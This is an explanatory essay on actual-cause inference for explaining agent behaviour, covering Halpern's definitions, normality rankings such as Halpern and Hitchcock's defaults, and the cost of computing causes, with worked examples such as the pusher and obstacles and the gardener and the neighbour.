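# Normality conditions in actual-cause inference for explaining agent behaviour

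## What an actual cause is

An actual cause is an event that brought about a particular outcome on a particular occasion. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists study actual causation because blame, liability, accident investigation and explanation all depend on it. Since the early 2000s, most formal work has described a situation as a set of variables linked by equations, and has tested for causes by changing some of the variables and working out what would have followed. The same method suits a robot, a game-playing program or any other artificial agent whose surroundings and actions have been recorded. A known weakness of the method is that it identifies far too many causes when every change is allowed. Normality conditions are rules that limit which changes are allowed.

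### General and actual causes

"Obstacles stop blocks" is a general causal claim, while "this obstacle stopped this block" is a claim about an actual cause. Philosophers also call this the distinction between type and token causation. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the standard examples of a general claim, that smoking causes lung cancer, and an actual one, that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused the cancer he got last year.

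A general claim about what can cause an event doesn't establish what actually caused it on a particular occasion. Every obstacle in a room can stop a block, but on a given push perhaps one of them was in the way, or none was. The essay *Type and Token Causality* uses this example and connects the distinction to what people want the knowledge for. General claims help with prediction, while actual causes matter to someone who wants to assign responsibility for a past event, explain it or judge how safe the system was. Asking why an agent did what it did on a particular run is a question about actual causes.

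### Models, interventions and counterfactuals

A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each, stating how the others fix its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, the gas level and the flame run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat runs from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The remaining variables are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The equations determine the variables on their left-hand sides, which are called *endogenous*. The other variables are *exogenous*, meaning their values come from outside the model, and a full set of exogenous values is a *context*. If the gas is connected, the knob is turned to 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on, the equations give a gas level of 3, a flame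 of 3 and well-done meat. If no variable depends on itself through other variables, a context determines the value of every variable.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations as they are. To set the flame to low, we replace the equation for Flame with Flame = 1. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3, because an intervention can change only the variables that depend on the one it sets. This situation is a counterfactual, meaning one that did not occur. The model implies that if the flame had been low, the meat would have been rare, but not that someone must have turned the knob down. David Lewis, whose 1973 theory shaped the modern debate, called such reasoning from effect to cause backtracking and excluded it from his tests for causation.

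The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* notes that causes and effects in this framework are usually values of variables. For example, Flame having the value 3, rather than the flame in general, caused the meat to be well done.

A causal model does not by itself identify the actual causes of an event, even when it describes a single occasion. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a window, Billy does not, and the window would break if either threw. The equation for the window includes Billy's throw as a variable, but Billy did not break the window. Identifying the actual causes requires a further criterion that combines the equations with the values the variables actually took.

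### Why "but for" is not enough

The obvious criterion is the lawyer's "but for" test, under which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without the event. In a model, this means intervening on the candidate cause and checking whether the outcome changes. This test works in the grill example.

The counterfactual dependence test fails on a second story about Suzy and Billy, which has become the standard test case. Both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so the shattering does not depend on her throw. Yet she plainly broke the bottle. Philosophers call this *preemption*, where one process produces the outcome and stops a backup that would otherwise have produced it.

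Writing ST and BT for the two throws, SH and BH for "Suzy's rock hits" and "Billy's rock hits", and BS for "bottle shatters", the equations are:

- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

Lewis handled some cases of preemption by letting causation run along a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. If an assassin fires and her partner, seeing this, holds his fire, the death depends on the bullet in mid-air, since by then the partner has given up. This approach fails in the rock-throwing example. If Suzy's hit is removed by setting SH to 0, the equations make Billy's rock hit the bottle, which still shatters. The shattering therefore doesn't depend on Suzy's hit, so the chain lacks its last link.

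### Halpern's definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition based on structural equations in 2001 and revised it in 2005. The version that Halpern proposed in 2015, the "modified" definition, is the simplest of the three, and Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, describe it as the most commonly used. Let X be a variable, or a set of variables, with actual value x. In a given model and context, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if three clauses hold:

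- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of variables, and an alternative value x′ for X, such that setting X to x′ while holding W at its actual values makes the outcome fail to occur.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

W is the *witness set*. If it is empty, AC2 is the "but for" test, so any single event that passes is an actual cause. AC3 is the minimality clause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

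All the work happens in AC2. For the bottle, the relevant runs of the model are these:

| Run | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, BH held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Billy does not throw, SH held at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suzy's throw sends a rock into the bottle and keeps Billy's rock from hitting it. These two effects cancel, so the plain test finds no dependence. Billy's rock did not hit, so BH may go into the witness set with its actual value of 0. This removes Billy's rock as a backup, and whether the bottle breaks now depends on Suzy's throw.

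No witness set makes the bottle's breaking depend on Billy's throw, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle and breaks it whether or not he throws. His throw also can't be part of a larger cause. Any set of changes that keeps the bottle intact has to include Suzy's throw or Suzy's hit, and each of those is already a cause alone, so AC3 rules out adding Billy's throw.

In the counterfactual that identifies Suzy's throw as a cause, Billy throws accurately and nothing is in the way, yet his rock fails to hit. This contradicts the model's equation for BH. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) contrasts this type of counterfactual with Lewis's ordinary ones and reports that the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock called it "explicitly nonforetracking". AC2 allows such situations because it requires the variables in the witness set to have their actual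 values but doesn't require that the combination could ever arise by itself.

Halpern added the requirement that witness variables keep their actual values in 2015. The earlier versions let these variables take other values too, so that one could suppose Billy had never thrown, and they needed an additional clause to avoid making Billy a cause in the same way. They still gave odd results. In an example by Brad Weslake, three switches each have the positions −1, 0 and 1, and a lamp lights if at least two of them match. Switch A is at 1 while B and C are both at −1, so the lamp is on whatever A's position. The earlier versions nonetheless count A's position as a cause, because one may suppose that B had been at 1, and in that case the lamp depends on A. The modified definition does not, because it allows B to be held only at its actual value. Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause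 under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier versions.

Under this definition, sometimes only a group of events is a cause. If lightning and an arsonist's match each suffice to burn down a forest, and both occur, changing either alone leaves the fire burning, so the cause is the pair and each member is only *part of a cause*. The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the model leaves out SH and BH and the bottle shatters if either child throws, the rock-throwing story has exactly the same structure as the forest fire. Suzy and Billy then become joint causes, because no variable represents whose rock hit the bottle. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is right, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful.

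### From an agent's record to a model

A log of an agent's behaviour typically contains, for each time step, where things were, what the agent did and where things were afterwards. To apply the definition, someone has to split this information into variables. Chuck and colleagues, who propose a new definition called functional actual cause, do this for simulated environments of the kind used in reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward). In one environment, an agent pushes a block around a small square area. The variables are the action, the pusher, the block, a target and three obstacles, and the outcome is the block's next position. The *state* is the values of all variables except the outcome.

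With one obstacle, a single time step can be written as follows:

- Action = π(Pusher, Block, Target, Obstacle)
- Next pusher = f(Pusher, Block, Obstacle, Action)
- Next block = g(Pusher, Block, Obstacle, Action)

Here π is the policy, the rule by which the agent turns what it observes into an action. Even if the policy is a large neural network, it counts here as one more equation. If the agent chooses partly at random, the random draw belongs in the context. The functions f and g are the dynamics, which describe how the world responds. The target does not appear in them because in this environment it is only a marked spot and obstructs nothing.

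If we want to know what made the agent act as it did, the outcome is the action and we examine the policy equation. If we instead want to know what made the result come about, the outcome is the block's next position and the equation is the dynamics.

The causes of an agent's action can be entirely different from the causes of its outcome. Suppose an agent's policy is to move its pusher two units right along a line if the target is to the right of the block, and otherwise to stay put. The pusher is at 49, the block at 50, an obstacle at 51 and the target at 80. The agent moves right, but the block doesn't move. The target's position caused the action, since the agent would have stayed put if the target had been at 30. The obstacle did not cause the action, because the policy ignores obstacles. It did cause the block to stay where it was, and the target had no part in that. Confusing the two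 would lead to the false explanation that the agent pushed because of the obstacle, or that the block stayed where it was because of the target.

The separation holds only if the action is treated as given when the question is about the result. Suppose the way had been clear and the block had moved. With the policy equation still in the model, moving the target to 30 would have changed the action, and through it the block's position, so the target would also be a cause of the result. That answer is valid, but it traces the result one step further back, and whoever asks the question has to decide beforehand whether they want that. In Chuck and colleagues' pushing data, the pusher takes random actions, so there is no policy to trace and the action is one more candidate cause.

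A model of a single time step is also simpler than the rock-throwing story because it has no intermediate variables. With the action given, every arrow runs from a current variable to one at the next step. Changing the candidate cause would not affect the other current variables, so holding them at their actual values makes no difference. AC2 therefore reduces to the "but for" test, and preemption does not arise, as Chuck and colleagues observe. Preemption can return when a model spans several steps, since facts such as "Billy's rock did not hit" then lie between the throw and the outcome.

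### What a normality condition is

A single alternative value is enough to satisfy AC2, however unrealistic that value is. A normality condition limits which counterfactuals may be used to show that something is a cause. It relies on information that the structural equations do not contain. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that there must be more to causality than these equations and added a theory of defaults, which are assumptions about how things typically go. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) presents the two senses of "normal" in this literature. A descriptive norm is what is statistically typical, and a prescriptive norm is what ought to be the case by law, by morality or by the proper working of a machine. A normality condition can take the form of a ranking, which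 admits only situations at least as normal as the actual one, or a probability, which gives more weight to likelier alternatives. It can also take the form of an independence condition, which excludes a variable if the outcome does not depend on it in the region of states where the agent actually was.

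## Why nearly everything counts as a cause

Without a normality condition, Halpern's definition makes nearly every variable in a detailed environment a cause. The argument runs:

1. If some alternative value of a variable would have changed the outcome, then the variable's actual value is a cause of the outcome.
2. In an environment with many objects, almost every variable has such a value.
3. So almost every variable is a cause of the outcome.

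Premise 1 also holds under the versions of the definition that came before 2015. Halpern proves that any event that passes the "but for" test is a cause under all three versions. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, describe the same principle as the starting point of many counterfactual accounts. Switching to another definition in this family therefore won't avoid the conclusion.

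Whether premise 2 holds in an environment depends on the range of values the modeller gives each variable. If an obstacle's possible positions exclude the block's path, the obstacle can't be a cause of the block's moving. The range also matters in one of Halpern's examples, where company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and company B dumps 60, when 80 is enough to kill the fish. Under the two earlier definitions, B is a cause of the deaths if A could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if A could only have dumped 0 or 100. In a log of an agent's surroundings, positions usually range over the whole room, which makes premise 2 easy to satisfy.

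### The pusher and the distant obstacle

Chuck and colleagues work through a small discrete version of their pushing environment. A pusher and an obstacle each have a position from 0 to 1,000 on a line, and a block starts at 500. The pusher moves two units to the right and takes the block along if it reaches it, unless the obstacle is in the way:

| Pusher starts at | Obstacle is at | Block ends at |
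|---|---|---|
| 499 | anywhere except 501 | 501 |
| 499 | 501 | 500 |
| 500 | anywhere except 501 or 502 | 502 |
| 500 | 501 | 500 |
| 500 | 502 | 501 |
| anywhere else | anywhere | 500 |

Suppose the pusher starts at 499, the obstacle is at 200 and the block ends at 501. To find out whether the obstacle's position is a cause by itself, we go through the three clauses:

- **AC1.** The obstacle was at 200 and the block ended at 501, so both events happened.
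- **AC2.** Move the obstacle to 501 and leave the pusher at 499. The block now stays at 500. The witness set can be empty.
- **AC3.** The obstacle is one variable, so the only smaller candidate is the empty set, and changing nothing leaves the block at 501.

The obstacle passes. Its being at 200, some 300 units behind the pusher, is an actual cause of the block's moving to 501.

The pusher's position also passes AC2, which requires only that at least one alternative would have changed the result. All 1,000 of the pusher's other positions would have changed it, compared with only one of the obstacle's 1,000, but AC2 treats the two variables alike. Chuck and colleagues point out that in a continuous version of the example, the reasoning is the same whether the obstacle is 30 metres away or 3 million.

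Suppose there are N obstacles on the line, none of them at 501. Any one of them would have stopped the block if it had been at 501, so each is a cause by itself, and the pusher brings the total to N + 1. With 100 obstacles there are 101 causes, though most people would name only the pusher. The minimality condition, AC3, doesn't shorten this list. It excludes combinations such as "the pusher and obstacle 17", but it can't exclude obstacle 17, which meets the other conditions by itself.

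The target can't be a cause of where the block goes, because it is absent from the block's equation. The obstacles aren't causes either if the pusher starts at 10, since the block then stays at 500 wherever they are. But whenever the pusher moves the block, the list of actual causes contains every variable that can ever affect a push. So the list reflects general knowledge, such as that obstacles stop blocks, when we wanted to know what moved the block on this occasion.

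Successes are especially likely to have many causes, because there are usually many ways to prevent one. The same is true of an agent's choices. If a delivery robot's policy is to drive on unless somebody is standing in front of it, the location of each person in the building is a cause of its driving on.

### Cases where distance is no help

It is tempting to ignore whatever is far away. Two more examples from Chuck and colleagues show why that isn't a general solution.

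A rocket launches if at least one of its two thrusters fires. A bird is flying around the field at one of the positions 0 to 1,000. If it is at exactly 500, it knocks out the wiring and the launch fails. Suppose both thrusters fire, the bird is at 200 and the rocket launches. The bird would have prevented the launch if it had been at 500, so its being at 200 is a cause of the launch.

The thrusters are a cause only as a pair, like the lightning and the match in the forest fire. Each thruster is therefore only part of a cause, whereas the bird is a complete cause even though it did nothing.

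Grading the causes does not change this. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a *degree of responsibility*, which *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2017) applies to the 2005 definition. It equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables we have to change before the outcome depends on the candidate cause. In an 11–0 election win, five other voters must switch before any one vote matters, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, the degree is 1 for each voter who backed the winner. Each thruster gets 1/2, because we first have to switch off the other one. The bird and every distant obstacle on the pusher's line get 1.

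The other example, which involves no physical space, is a chatbot that repeats whatever number from 1 to 1,000 its user enters. A software engineer has 1,000 possible actions, and only action 500 affects the bot, by making it crash and output 0. The user enters 500, the engineer takes action 200 and the bot outputs 500. Because action 500 would have changed the output, action 200 is a cause of it.

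Suppose the output is offensive. Chuck and colleagues conclude that the engineer is solely responsible under the definition. That is too strong, because the user's entry passes the same test, but it is still odd that not crashing the bot puts the engineer on a par with the user. They add that a reinforcement-learning agent in the engineer's place would always destroy the output if there were any chance of its being offensive. That would follow only if training penalised the agent for every bad outcome of which it was a cause in this sense, as it would if a designer used the definition to assign penalties.

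A stricter definition doesn't exclude these causes either. Chuck and colleagues also test all three examples against *direct sufficiency*, a condition from Sander Beckers under which the candidate's actual value must produce the outcome whatever values the remaining variables take. The candidates can meet this condition because variables in the witness set are held fixed and so don't count among the remaining ones. If we hold the pusher at 499, no other variables remain, and an obstacle at 200 guarantees that the block ends at 501. If we hold one thruster on, the rocket launches with the bird at 200 whether or not the other thruster fires.

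### The Queen of England and the flowers

Philosophers know this difficulty from the debate about omissions, where the supposed cause is someone's failure to act. Someone neglects their flowers, and the flowers wither. They would have lived if the Queen of England had watered them, so is her failure to do so a cause of their withering?

We can model this by giving each person a variable that is 1 if they water the flowers and 0 if they don't. The flowers live if any variable is 1, but all of them are actually 0. Changing any one to 1 would save the flowers, so everybody alive is a cause of their death, the Queen as much as the owner. The obstacles work the same way, since the block stops if any one of them is at 501, and none is.

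Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, discuss a less remote candidate cause. A homeowner is on holiday, the weather is hot and dry, the neighbour doesn't water the flowers and they die. Their death depends on the weather and on the neighbour in the same way, yet several authors hold that the weather was a cause and the neighbour's negligence was not. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism, where a theory that considers only patterns of dependence can't distinguish the two factors. They also identify a problem of disagreement, since other authors do count the neighbour's negligence as a cause and no single theory can fit everyone's judgement.

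A drastic remedy is to deny that absences cause anything, as Beebee (2004) does, though she concedes that this view seems deeply unpopular. She holds that causation is a relation between events, and that Smith's failure to water her office plants is not an event, so it can't have caused their death.

Refusing to count absences as causes doesn't help much in explaining an agent's recorded behaviour. An obstacle's position of 200 is an ordinary value of a variable, and it sounds like an absence only if we redescribe it as "not being at 501". Excluding absences would also rule out omissions that an investigator needs, such as a robot's failure to brake.

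### This is not confounding

A distant obstacle on the list is a *spurious cause*, meaning that the outcome did not depend on it in the actual circumstances. The obstacle was well out of the way, so moving it around would have made no difference. This use of "spurious" differs from the statistical one.

In statistics, a spurious association usually comes from confounding, where two things go together because a third drives both. Suppose a lamp lights up whenever the pusher receives a command to move. In the log, the lamp and the block's movement go together. But if we intervene and switch the lamp off, the block still moves, so the lamp fails AC2. Causal models are good at excluding such variables, and *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) lists separating association from cause and effect among their main advantages.

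Unlike the lamp, the obstacle has almost no association with the block's movement in a log of random positions, because it is at 501 in only about one run in a thousand. Yet an intervention that puts it there does stop the block. More data or a randomised experiment would rule out the lamp as a cause but confirm the obstacle as one. A learned model may contain dependences that the environment lacks, but such errors are not the source of the problem, because the obstacle counts as a cause even when we know the equations perfectly.

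### Perhaps they really are causes

One can accept all these verdicts as correct. On this view, sometimes called egalitarianism, all the causes are equally genuine, and choosing which ones to report is a matter of pragmatics, meaning what is worth saying to a particular listener. It is true that the block would not have moved if the obstacle had been at 501. People leave this out of their explanations because it is too obvious to mention, just as someone explaining why they arrived on time wouldn't mention that the bridge hadn't collapsed.

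There are good reasons to hold this position. Chuck and colleagues themselves describe the extra causes as "technically correct". The position can also account for the neighbour. If she had promised to water the flowers, most people would call her negligence a cause of their death, although the promise does not change how the flowers depend on water. An egalitarian can say that her omission was a cause all along and that the promise made it worth mentioning.

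In *Of Humean Bondage*, Hitchcock (2003) questions whether there is one causal relation for philosophers to analyse, and argues that an account of causation should capture the many ways in which events can be connected. If he is right, the obstacle may well be a cause in one broad sense, but that doesn't settle whether an explanation should use that sense.

The egalitarian still needs a rule for choosing which causes to mention, because an explanation that lists 101 causes of one push is useless. Calling the selection "pragmatics" doesn't supply that rule. Reyd and colleagues cite Tim Miller's argument that an explanation has to be contrastive and selective, and that a list of weighted contributions isn't yet an explanation. People in conversation can usually rely on a shared sense of what matters, but a program that generates explanations needs someone to give it a rule.

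A learning agent has the same need. If every obstacle in the room is always a cause, the agent has to track all of them and can't exploit the fact that nearly all are irrelevant at nearly every moment. Chuck and colleagues argue that this makes it hard for an agent to perform well and stay robust.

So we need a normality condition whether we build it into the definition of a cause or apply it afterwards as a filter, and the same condition would produce the same short list either way. The two approaches differ in how to read that list. For an egalitarian, the absence of an obstacle is a true cause, left off the list because nobody needed to hear about it. On that view, someone who wants to know everything that could have stopped the robot needs the long list.

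### The cost of computing causes

Any non-empty set of variables could turn out to be a cause. Ten variables give 1,023 such sets, and twenty give over a million. To test them all, a program also has to try different alternative values and witness sets. Reyd and colleagues give the size of the exhaustive search, in which each variable is left alone, fixed at its actual value (which puts it in the witness set), or fixed at another value (which makes it part of the candidate cause). A variable with d values therefore multiplies the number of combinations by d + 1. The rock-throwing story has four two-valued variables besides the outcome, which makes 3⁴ = 81 combinations. A pusher and ten obstacles with 1,001 positions each make 1,002¹¹, or about 10³³.

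The successful push is an easy case to search. Every variable counts as a cause by itself, so AC3 excludes all larger sets, and the search needs at most 1,000 trials for each of the eleven variables. The search takes much longer when the obstacles are not causes. For example, if the pusher starts at 10 and the block stays put, no set of obstacles is a cause, but a program that can only run the model, without analysing its equations, has to try all of the roughly 10³⁰ arrangements of the ten obstacles to be certain of that.

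Knowing the equations allows shortcuts, but probably none that always works. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause is *NP-complete* under the 2015 definition. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a proof of a "yes" is quick to check, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Nobody knows a method that solves them quickly in every case. Here the proof is a witness set and an alternative value, which are hard to find but which we can check by running the model once.

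His proof turns a known hard problem into a question about causes. The known problem is satisfiability: given a logical formula φ over the true-or-false variables X₁ to Xₙ, does any assignment of values make it true? Halpern builds this model, with U as the context:

- X₀ = U
- Xᵢ = X₀, for each i from 1 to n
- Y = X₀ and φ

If U is 0, every variable is 0, including Y. To test whether X₀ = 0 is a cause of Y = 0, we set X₀ to 1. This turns all the other Xs to 1, except those in the witness set, which stay at 0. Each choice of witness set thus gives a different assignment of values to the formula's variables, and Y becomes 1 exactly when the assignment makes φ true. So X₀ = 0 is a cause of Y = 0 if and only if φ is satisfiable, and a quick test for causes would also be a quick test for satisfiability.

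When a candidate cause has several variables, a checker must also show that it is minimal, meaning that no smaller set of those variables would do. This is a *co-NP* question, which means that a proof of a "no" answer can be checked quickly. Halpern shows that the whole task is complete for the class Dᴾ, whose problems combine an NP question with a co-NP question.

Checking a cause is even harder under the earlier definitions. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues prove that under the 2005 version it is complete for D₂ᴾ, the counterpart of Dᴾ one level higher in the standard hierarchy of hard problems. It is harder because that version has an additional clause that must hold for every subset of certain variables. They conclude that computing causes will probably be difficult in practice, and suggest looking for easier special cases. They mention, for example, a set of models of complex legal cases,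 in which each variable affected only a small part of the model.

All these results concern the worst case, and Halpern's proof for single events relies on variables between the cause and the outcome, which a model of one time step doesn't have. Testing one variable in such a model takes only one trial per alternative value, but for sets of variables, the number of combinations still grows rapidly with the size of the set.

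Reyd and colleagues found that earlier methods that stay close to the definition either enumerate every possibility or use logic solvers that require two-valued variables and known equations. Their own algorithm is approximate because it keeps only the most promising interventions at each round, but it handles variables with more than two values and models with randomness. They also prove that a search can start from the outcome's direct inputs and work backwards through the causal graph without missing any causes. This shortens the search considerably in a deep model, but in a model of a single push every obstacle is already a direct input, so the first stage alone involves 1,001¹¹ combinations instead of 1,002¹¹.

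Better search wouldn't shorten the list of causes either. Reyd and colleagues use Halpern's definition without a normality condition, so even if their algorithm ran perfectly, it would return the distant obstacles along with the pusher. The algorithm also assumes that each variable has discrete values. A continuous position has infinitely many alternatives to check, so Chuck and colleagues made the pusher's positions discrete before applying Halpern's definition.

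## Normality as a ranking of possible situations

One way to shorten the list of causes is to rank situations by how normal they are and ignore every counterfactual that is less normal than what actually happened. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock add this ranking to a causal model without changing its equations. Two people can therefore agree on how the world works and still disagree about what caused an outcome, because they rank situations differently.

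### How the ranking works

A situation, which Halpern and Hitchcock call a world, gives a value to every endogenous variable. It doesn't have to obey the equations, so "Billy throws accurately, nothing is in the way and his rock misses" is a situation too. We write s ≽ t when s is at least as normal as t. This relation is a *partial preorder*:

- Every situation is at least as normal as itself.
- If s ≽ t and t ≽ r, then s ≽ r.
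- Some pairs may be incomparable, with neither s ≽ t nor t ≽ s.

Two different situations s and t can also be equally normal, if s ≽ t and t ≽ s both hold. This differs from being incomparable, which means that whoever drew up the ranking isn't prepared to compare them.

Ranking situations one by one would be tedious, so Halpern and Hitchcock offer a rough rule based on the typical values of individual variables. A situation s is more normal than t if some variables have more typical values in s and none has a less typical one. If some variables have more typical values in s and others in t, the two situations are incomparable, unless there is a special reason to weigh one difference above the other. Halpern and Hitchcock also treat it as typical for variables to take the values their equations give.

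The ranking enters the definition through AC2, which now counts a change to a candidate cause only if the resulting situation is at least as normal as the actual one. Suppose somebody lights a match and a fire starts. The fire depends on both the match and the oxygen in the air. A situation without the lit match is at least as normal as what happened, so the match is a cause. A situation without oxygen is much less normal, so the oxygen is only a background condition. In a laboratory chamber that technicians usually keep free of oxygen, the presence of oxygen would also be a cause.

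The ranking determines which true counterfactuals we may use to identify causes, but it doesn't change which counterfactuals are true. For example, there would have been no fire without oxygen, however abnormal a situation without oxygen is. Halpern and Hitchcock present this restriction as a formal version of an observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller that when people imagine how an outcome could have been different, they tend to undo the exceptional events that led to it and leave the routine ones alone.

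The ranking excludes some causes and grades the rest. Halpern and Hitchcock call a counterfactual that shows something to be a cause a *witness*, and the group of variables held fixed to reach it the *witness set*. A cause can have several witnesses, and the most normal one determines its grade. The grades are comparative, not numerical, and Halpern and Hitchcock predict that people will name the cause with the highest grade.

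One of their examples is a chain of accidents. A lit match ignites rum aboard a ship, the ship burns, Lloyd's suffers a large insurance loss, and a ruined executive kills himself. Each link needed an unusual condition, such as the rum being near the match or the executive being unstable. His death depends on the match only if all of these conditions stay in place, so the witness for the match is abnormal. His death depends on the insurance loss as long as he is unstable, even if everything else returns to normal. The loss therefore gets a higher grade as a cause than the match, which fits courts' reluctance to trace responsibility down long chains.

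This result relies on the 2005 definition, to which Halpern and Hitchcock attach their ranking. Under that definition, we can suppose that the match was never lit while we examine the insurance loss. The 2015 definition requires us to hold the burning ship and the policy fixed and suppose that Lloyd's lost nothing, which violates an equation. If such violations are atypical, that situation is less normal than the actual one, and the loss no longer counts as a cause.

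Suzy's throw raises the same difficulty. Under the 2005 version we can suppose that neither child threw, which is normal enough. Under the 2015 version we have to suppose that Billy throws accurately and fails to hit. The rough rule makes that situation incomparable with what happened, so Suzy's throw no longer counts as a cause of the bottle breaking. Anyone who adds a ranking to the 2015 definition has to decide which breaches to tolerate. A model of a single time step avoids the problem, because no current variable depends on another.

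### The gardener and the neighbour

Suppose a gardener has the job of watering some flowers and a neighbour has no such duty. The weather is hot, neither of them waters the flowers, and they die. The typical values are that the gardener waters and the neighbour doesn't:

| Situation | Gardener waters | Neighbour waters | Flowers | Compared with what happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | no | no | die | |
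| Gardener does her job | yes | no | live | more normal |
| Neighbour steps in | no | yes | live | less normal |

The gardener's failure to water is a cause, but the neighbour's is not. If the neighbour had promised to help, her watering would be typical too, so her failure to water would also be a cause.

The ranking excludes the Queen's failure to water the plants as a cause in the same way as the neighbour's. *Absence and Abnormality* makes the comparison with Jeff Bezos, who also failed to water the author's plants. A theory based only on dependence counts both omissions as causes, while one that requires a transfer of energy counts neither. In 2005, Sarah McGrath proposed adding a normality criterion to the dependence test, and Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking can express her view.

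The rule has an awkward consequence when things go well. Suppose the gardener waters the flowers and they live. They would have died if she had neglected them, but neglecting them is less normal than watering them, so under the rule her watering is not a cause of their survival. Likewise, if a robot brakes for a pedestrian as its designers intended, its braking is not a cause of the pedestrian's safety.

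A referee of *Graded Causation and Defaults* raised this worry about typical events. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations already record every dependence, and that the concept of an actual cause is useful partly because it is selective. That is a fair answer for accidents, where we are looking for what went wrong. It is less satisfying for an agent's ordinary successes, where the list of causes may be empty. If we dropped the cut-off and kept only the grades, the gardener's watering would be a cause with a low grade, but the distant obstacles would also become causes again.

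### Same equations, different verdicts

Halpern and Hitchcock introduced the ranking partly to solve the problem of isomorphism, which arises, for example, in cases of bogus prevention. An assassin has poison but changes his mind about using it. A bodyguard, unaware of this, puts an antidote in the victim's coffee, and the victim survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival, since there was no poison to neutralise.

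The victim survives if the assassin refrains or the bodyguard adds the antidote, and the forest burns if lightning strikes or the arsonist drops a match. The two stories have the same equation with different labels, and both conditions hold in each. Any definition based only on equations and actual values must therefore treat the antidote like the match. The 2005 definition counts each as a cause, while the 2015 definition counts each as part of a cause, which is hardly more plausible for the antidote.

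The ranking treats the two stories differently. The forest survives only if there is neither lightning nor a match. Lightning and the match are both unusual, so that situation is more normal than the actual one and the match is a cause. The victim dies only if the assassin uses the poison and the bodyguard adds no antidote. Poisoning is less typical than refraining, but not adding an antidote is more typical than adding one. By the rough rule, the situation in which the victim dies is incomparable with the actual one, so the antidote isn't a cause. The assassin's restraint isn't a cause either, a result Halpern and Hitchcock don't find especially counterintuitive. Halpern's earlier theory of 2008 required any two situations to be comparable, so he would have had to rank the poisoning as less normal.

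In another of their stories, two bodyguards want to look like heroes. One puts an antidote in the victim's cup, and the other adds poison only after seeing that the antidote is there. The victim lives. Most people say the antidote did not save him, because adding it brought about the poisoning. Yet this case has the same structure as a preemption story in which we do want to count the event as a cause. The witness would be a cup with poison and no antidote. That violates the equation for the second bodyguard's plan, so the rough rule can exclude it.

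### Same equations, different judges

The other problem is that philosophers disagree about whether the neighbour's failure to water the flowers was a cause of their death, even when they agree that the flowers died because of both the hot weather and the lack of water. Halpern and Hitchcock assign each camp a different ranking of three situations: the actual one, one with cool weather ("cool") and one in which the neighbour waters the flowers ("watered").

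| View of omissions | Ranking | Is the neighbour's failure a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Never causes | cool ≻ actual ≻ watered | No |
| Secondary causes | cool ≻ watered ≽ actual | Yes, with a lower grade than the weather |
| Always genuine causes | cool and watered equally normal, both at least as normal as actual | Yes, on a par with the weather |
| Causes if they violate a norm | watered ≽ actual only if she ought to have watered | It depends on her duties |

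The notation s ≻ t means that s is strictly more normal than t. All four camps can be consistent, because they apply the same definition with different rankings.

The table may not capture what they really think. The philosopher Michael Moore denies that omissions are causes, but Fischer, in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, doubts that he believes absences are more normal than events. People, for example, breathe more often than they don't. Moore's point is about what kind of thing a cause is, and it doesn't depend on what is normal. So the first ranking gives Moore's verdict without his reason for it. Using this ranking also requires telling omissions from actions, which isn't always easy. Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether someone who survives poison gas by holding her breath has done something or merely failed to breathe.

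### Which sense of "normal"?

A ranking can be based on what is frequent, on what a rule permits or requires, or on proper functioning. For example, a car engine that breaks down fails to meet a standard of proper functioning, though not a moral standard.

These senses often coincide, and people easily shift from one to another. Halpern and Hitchcock mention that schools used to make left-handed children write with their right hands, as though everyone ought to do what most people do. Bear and Knobe (2017) found that what people call normal reflects both what they think is average and what they think is ideal.

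Experiments by Joshua Knobe and others suggest that rules affect causal judgements even when frequency doesn't distinguish the candidate causes. In a story by Knobe and Fraser, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take them. Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, leaving none for the receptionist to write down an important message. Participants rated their agreement with "Professor Smith caused the problem" at 2.2 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3, and with the same claim about the assistant at −1.2.

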